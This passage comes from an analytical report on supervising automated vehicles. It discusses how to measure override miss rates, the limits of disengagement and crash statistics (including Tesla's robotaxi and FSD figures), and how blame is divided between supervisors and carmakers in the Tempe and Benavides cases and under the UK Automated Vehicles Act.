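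The improvement in lane keeping is also less certain than the paper suggests. Drivers with backup spent 4 percent of the time partly off the road, compared with 7 percent for manual drivers. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers ask readers to treat all the results as comparisons between designs, not as estimates for real roads. The desktop simulator handled poorly, and a backup that could brake for obstacles might have done much better.

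The reverse arrangement, with automation backing up a human driver, still makes sense despite these problems, because people seem to watch the road better when they are driving. Suppose the automation misses 1 hazard in 100 in either role, while a human misses 1 in 10 when supervising and 1 in 50 when driving. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard once in 1,000 when the human supervises and once in 5,000 when the human drives. For this to work, the backup must not interfere with an attentive driver, so braking or firm steering should return control immediately, wherever the driver is looking.

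Drivers might also let themselves be distracted more often if they know the car will compensate for their lapses. Two of the Delft groups therefore had a hidden backup and believed they were driving an ordinary car. They were no less distracted than the drivers who could see the backup's status. Carmakers would struggle to hide the backup anyway, since owners would notice the car steering itself. A driver who doesn't know the automation is on may also not understand why the wheel resists.

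### Matching the design to the time available

The times in the table are rough estimates from the examples and experiments above. The last column covers only overrides, because a design can have good evidence on trust and hardly any on safety.

| Design | Step it mainly supports | Time it needs | Effect on reported trust | Evidence on missed and needless overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and planned path | Watch, predict | Several seconds to compare the display with the road | The path raised it; boxes did not clearly do so | Weak and mixed on missed overrides; none on needless ones |
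| Stated prediction about another driver | Predict | About 5 seconds at walking pace | Unknown | None for the design sketched here |
| Uncertainty display | Predict, decide | Has to appear before the hazard is urgent | Rose in one experiment, fell in another | Limited: earlier takeovers in one experiment, which may include needless ones |
| Question to the driver | Decide | About 3.5 seconds, with room to wait | Unknown | Indirect |
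| Shared steering | Act | Under a second if the driver's hands are on the wheel | Higher than with traded control, in exploratory results | Promising on missed overrides in one small simulator study; none on needless ones |
| Backup automation | Watch | 1.5 to 3 seconds of distraction before it starts | Not measured; satisfaction similar to supervised automation | Mixed: more attentive drivers, but many collisions with the prototype |

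On the Swedish test track, the obstacle came into view about three seconds before impact. A message or question would have come too late, but shared steering might have helped drivers who had their hands on the wheel and began to turn it. When merging from the kerb, the car can wait, so a carmaker could have it state its prediction and ask what the other vehicle is doing, while letting the driver hold the car with the brake at any point.

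## Judging whether supervision works, and who is at fault when it fails

A company that adds a warning, a display or a second crew member needs to know whether its supervisors then catch more of the car's errors. Counting crashes takes too long because they are rare, and it misses the errors that people caught. An assessor has to look at conflicts, in which the car will hit something unless somebody or something reacts, and record what the supervisor did in each.

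### What to measure

The miss rate is the number of missed overrides divided by the number of conflicts that needed an override. The needless-override rate is the number of needless overrides divided by the number of conflicts that the car would have handled. An assessor needs both, because a supervisor who brakes at every conflict has a miss rate of zero.

Suppose a cautious supervisor misses 1 percent of needed overrides and intervenes needlessly in 20 percent of the other conflicts, while a relaxed colleague misses 5 percent and intervenes needlessly in 2 percent. Suppose also, as in the earlier obstacle example, that a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless override.

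| Conflicts that the car cannot handle | Cautious supervisor's loss over 10,000 conflicts | Relaxed supervisor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,790 | 5,130 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,079 | 693 |

A cautious supervisor is the better choice for an early prototype, but a less cautious one is better once the car is mature. A company that trains its staff on the prototype and never retrains them may therefore end up with needless overrides.

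The assessor should also record the time margin, or how long before the last possible moment the supervisor acted. Two people may catch every error in a test, one with two seconds to spare and the other with a fifth of a second. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a second. If the average margin is 1.5 seconds, about 0.1 percent of overrides come too late. This rises to 2.3 percent if the average is 1 second, and to 16 percent if it is half a second. A few dozen conflicts are enough to reveal a half-second drop in the average, while detecting the change by counting misses would take much longer. Very late responses are probably more common than a bell curve predicts, so these percentages are likely too low.

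Having instructors inject faults is the only practical way to get enough conflicts. If a car needs an override once every 50,000 miles, a company would have to drive 15 million miles to observe 300. It could stage that many on a closed course in a few weeks. But drivers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues watched the road more closely after a single surprise, so each person's first fault is the most informative. The assessor should report that result separately, and should also mix in odd but harmless behaviour by the car to see how often people override that too.

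### How much a clean record proves

Suppose supervisors face 300 independent conflicts and miss none. If their true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of missing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but the true rate could still be just below that. When supervisors miss none, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of conflicts.

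| Conflicts without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

Independence is a demanding condition. If ten drivers face 30 conflicts each, one who misunderstands the car may make the same mistake many times, and each further success by one who understands it well adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conflicts per driver and r is the correlation between one driver's results. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 conflicts count as only about 44 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 percent to nearly 7 percent.

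The limit also applies only to the kinds of conflict in the test. For example, a driver who brakes for 300 stationary cars may still not brake for a bus, because they expect it to give way.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years California required companies that tested automated vehicles to report their disengagements, and journalists used the figures to rank the companies. A low count can come from good software or from a poor supervisor. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles. An alert driver catches all ten and takes over another 40 times to be safe, for a total of 50 disengagements. A complacent driver catches seven and takes over three more times, for a total of ten. The complacent driver's record looks five times as good, although that driver missed three dangerous errors.

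A company that judged its drivers by this number would also discourage them from intervening.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has dropped its requirement that companies report every deactivation of the automation, including precautionary and routine ones, because the requirement "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only when the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

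According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state also wants data on immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, and has expanded collision reporting. Inside Global Tech reports that a company's exact duties depend on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that some of the new rules took effect immediately and that the state is phasing in others.

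The new data should be more useful for finding faulty equipment and cars that block the road, but they may be less useful for judging supervision. If a test driver stops a car that is about to merge in front of a bus, the software may be working as designed but have made a bad prediction. This probably does not count as a malfunction, so the override might not appear in the data unless the driver brakes hard.

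### What would have happened without the override

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to sort overrides into needed and needless ones. They replay a recording of the car's surroundings up to the moment the supervisor intervened, then remove the supervisor's input and let the software keep driving. If the simulated car crashes, the override was needed.

As with Waymo's simulation of its 2018 collision, the result depends on what the engineers assume about other road users. In the earlier example, a robotaxi pulls out from the kerb when a van approaching at 30 mph is two seconds away. Suppose a supervisor stops the robotaxi in time and the van drives past. If the engineers simulate the scene without the override and replay the van's recorded motion, the van hits the robotaxi, so the override appears necessary. If they instead simulate a van driver who brakes fully, the van can stop short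 as long as the driver reacts within about 1.1 seconds, and the override then appears unnecessary.

The better approach is to vary the assumption and report how often a crash results. Volvo did something similar when it simulated the Tempe crash with 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. If 70 percent of van drivers would react in time, the supervisor averted a 30 percent chance of a crash, which makes the override a good one even though most simulated runs end safely.

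Simulating takeovers cannot reveal missed overrides, because nobody took over in those cases. Engineers can find some missed overrides by searching recordings for near misses in which the supervisor did nothing. A company also has a conflict of interest when it writes the driving software, builds the simulation and decides which results to publish. An outside auditor could reduce this conflict by choosing takeovers at random and rerunning them in simulation.

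### What a supervised car's crash record can show

A supervised car's crash rate is its rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share of them that its supervisor misses, leaving aside crashes that other people or the overrides cause. In the earlier reliability example, the two supervised cars crashed equally often, even though without supervisors one would have crashed ten times as often as the other.

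No one can tell these cars apart by their crash records alone, but the number of overrides could show the difference, because the supervisor catches 99 errors for every crash in the worse car and 9 in the better one. A company that publishes its crashes but not how many overrides were needed therefore leaves out the most important figure for deciding whether the car can drive alone.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

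By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, two with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* calculates a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on about 800,000 miles driven. Monitors were aboard for most of that distance.

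How bad Tesla's Robotaxi crash rate looks depends on the human benchmark used. Jalopnik gives three benchmarks, and Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers*, adds one that accounts for crashes nobody reports to the police.

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Robotaxi crash rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, adjusted for under-reporting | 200,000 | 3.5 times as high |
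| Minor collisions, Tesla's estimate | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 9 times |
| Major collisions, Tesla's estimate | 699,000 | 12 times |

None of these is a fair comparison. By November, federal records contained 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. People rarely call the police after a bump at that speed, so the comparison exaggerates how much worse the robotaxis are.

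The monitors bias the figures the other way. Without them, the cars would have had 28 crashes if the monitors prevented half, or 140 if they prevented nine in ten, which is one every 5,700 miles. When Jacobs reported on the first crashes in 2025, in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, Tesla had not released figures on how often its monitors intervened. Outsiders cannot choose between these estimates without such figures.

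*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, attributes 19 of the 43 crashes to cars with monitors and 24 to driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. The driverless cars therefore crashed about once every 83,000 miles, a lower rate than cars with monitors. This difference doesn't show that monitors made the cars less safe, because the driverless cars ran later, with newer software, and Tesla probably removed monitors first where it expected the fewest problems.

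If Tesla's mileage is right and no reports are missing, its driverless cars crashed less often per mile after late July than before. Tesla had disclosed 380,000 driverless miles by then, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. The cars had roughly one crash every 42,000 miles up to that point and one every 107,000 afterwards. Motorhead argues that safety has deteriorated, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the distance driven rose faster.

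Even the record of who was driving is unreliable. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving but Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged. Three of them have happened since the first cars went driverless.

Tesla prefers to measure safety by counting harmful events. According to a company report summarized in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, Tesla's driverless cars covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026 without injuring anybody, setting off an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla also estimated how many such events human drivers would have caused over the same distance. As with other clean records, zero events are compatible with a true average of up to about three over that distance.

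| Event | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Highest robotaxi rate compatible with zero events |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 33 percent of the human rate |
| Collision that sets off an airbag | 4.1 | 73 percent |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 5.8 times the human rate |

If Tesla's estimates for human drivers are right, the record is good evidence that the robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, but almost no evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. Those estimates may not be right. The robotaxis kept mostly to slow streets, and Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out one crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Leaving out that crash is reasonable if the estimate for human drivers leaves out the same kind of crash.

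AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* points out that the figures also exclude miles with monitors aboard and the Cybercab prototypes that test drivers supervise from behind a steering wheel. Those prototypes had four reported crashes in September alone, one at 53 mph. The exclusion is fair for a claim about driverless cars, but because of it the report cannot support claims about faster roads.

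### The dispute over supervised FSD

Far more people use FSD in their own cars, but the federal data on those cars are thinner. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a Level 2 crash if the automation was on within the 30 seconds before it and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report some crashes with only property damage. A robotaxi's scrape may therefore appear in the data when the same scrape in an owner's car would not.

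According to Motorhead, Tesla cars with driver assistance engaged had 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, and such crashes had more than doubled in a year both on and off highways. NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the increase does not establish that the cars became more dangerous. NHTSA also warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. IIHS has asked NHTSA to start collecting mileage in a standard form.

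Tesla's executives have claimed that a car using FSD is ten times as safe as one with a human driver. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They made four objections, drawing on a Reuters investigation.

The senators' most serious objection is that Tesla compares crashes of different severity. It counts airbag deployments in its own cars but compares them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. If airbags deployed in only half of the tow-away crashes, this choice alone would double FSD's apparent advantage. Tesla replies in its methodology that, of the federal sources it considered, the tow-away data come closest to its own definition of a major collision. The senators point out that federal airbag data also exist.

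They also object that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many of its safety features. Tesla responds by comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison. This addresses the difference in age. It also weakens the objection that a bad crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, since that can happen in manual driving too.

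But drivers choose when to use FSD. As a made-up example, suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and Teslas crash 0.5 times per million miles on easy roads and 2 times on hard ones. If drivers do 80 percent of their FSD miles and 40 percent of their manual miles on easy roads, FSD's crash rate is 0.8 per million miles and the manual rate is 1.4. FSD then appears to prevent 43 percent of crashes. Tesla separates highways from other roads, which removes part of this effect, but a quiet suburban street and a busy junction both count as non-highway.

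The remaining objection is about how long before a crash FSD use should still count. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on in the last five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30. Neither window is clearly right. Drivers in simulators have needed eight to ten seconds to steady a car after taking over, so Tesla's window could miss a crash that follows a failed recovery. But at motorway speed a car travels about 900 metres in NHTSA's 30 seconds, and the driver alone may have caused the crash in that time. Tesla could publish both figures so that readers can see how much the choice of window changes the results.

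Tesla acknowledges that its estimate for the average American driver may be too high or too low, but calls the benefit of supervised FSD "clear and undeniable". A benefit is plausible, but the published comparison is too weak to justify that description. Even a perfect comparison would show only that FSD and an attentive owner are safer together than the owner alone.

The senators want companies to report their mileage, the conditions in which their cars drive and the data behind their safety claims. Their proposal would make the crash rates more comparable, but it would not separate the car's performance from the driver's, because companies would not have to report how many overrides were necessary.

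### Do people blame supervisors too readily?

When a supervised car crashes, most people first blame the human. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people online one of five short stories. In every story, a car drove itself well for a long time, met a situation it did not recognize and signaled the driver to take over at once, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, reading news articles, briefly thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

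Participants used 100-point scales to rate the driver's awareness and ability to avoid the crash, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were. They rated the driver's awareness about 31 points lower when the driver was distracted. But they did not hold drivers less responsible when they thought them less able to intervene. Responsibility ratings were about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver, and about 65 points lower for the car. Participants blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as those who had chosen to look at a screen.

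Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because people can't help losing attention when they supervise automation for a long time. That is a fair objection for the driver who was daydreaming. But participants may have blamed the driver who was reading the news for deciding to read, in which case the driver's reduced ability is no excuse. Participants were also never told that the crash was unavoidable, so they could assume that a better driver would have avoided it. And they read only a paragraph of text, while a jury hears for weeks about how the company designed and advertised the car.

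### A prosecution, a verdict and a statute

In the Tempe case, only the supervisor faced criminal charges. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged the supervisor with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family.

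A civil court can divide the fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

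Tesla has appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November the company was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. Angulo and Benavides's estate reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's reputation for safety had misled the driver and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

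The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Once the government has authorized a car as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom prosecutors can't charge for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user must still take over when the car signals them to, and loses the immunity if they don't do so within a set period.

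| | Tempe | Benavides | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Criminal | Civil | Mainly criminal and regulatory |
| Supervisor | Convicted of endangerment | Bears most of the fault | Immune while an authorized car drives itself |
| Company | No criminal charges | 33 percent at fault, under appeal | Answers to the regulator for how the car drives |

The Act would not have helped either of these supervisors. It treats a car as driving autonomously only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately, and people had to monitor both Uber's test car and the Tesla. Anyone who supervises a Level 2 car in Britain still counts as its driver. The Act does restrict misleading marketing, one of the complaints in the Benavides case.

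### How much to hold against the supervisor

The case for holding supervisors responsible starts with their choices. The Tempe operator accepted a job that consisted of watching the road, and McGee reached for his phone in a moving car. Both had a brake pedal within reach, and the people they hit had no choice. If the law excused such conduct, drivers would have less reason to put the phone away. Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* that a manufacturers' association says the Benavides verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour. In *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, Kang (2026) reports that business groups also warn the verdict could stifle new products.

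The argument for blaming the company is that lapses of attention are a predictable result of giving someone reliable automation to watch. The company decides how the car monitors its driver, what it is called and how many people sit in it, and can change these things for every car at once. Punishing one driver after a crash does little to make the next one more attentive. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

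The lawyers have an obvious interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose better driver monitoring would cost a carmaker $5 million and prevent crashes that do $10 million of harm. A carmaker that expects to pay for a third of the harm would save only $3.3 million, so it has no financial reason to install the monitoring. If it expected to pay for all of the harm, it would save $10 million and have a reason to. Drivers have a reason to stay attentive whoever pays, because a crash could injure them.

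Blaming the company need not excuse the supervisor, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. McGee and the Tempe operator both chose to do something other than supervise, and it is hard to see why weak oversight or a misleading name should clear them entirely. The case is weaker against a supervisor who was watching the road but still failed to override when needed. A court could ask how many attentive people would have caught the same error with the same warning and time to react. On the Swedish test track, 21 of 76 trained or instructed drivers hit an obstacle, nearly all of them with their eyes on the road. When more than a quarter of people fail in the same way, failing is weak evidence of carelessness. A supervisor is not at fault if the car crosses into the oncoming lane before anybody could react.

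Companies could supply this evidence from the car's recordings and from tests with injected faults. Outsiders now often lack even a description of the crash. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes in federal filings, with parts of the records redacted. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the crash narrative, the part most likely to show whether the driver had time to act.
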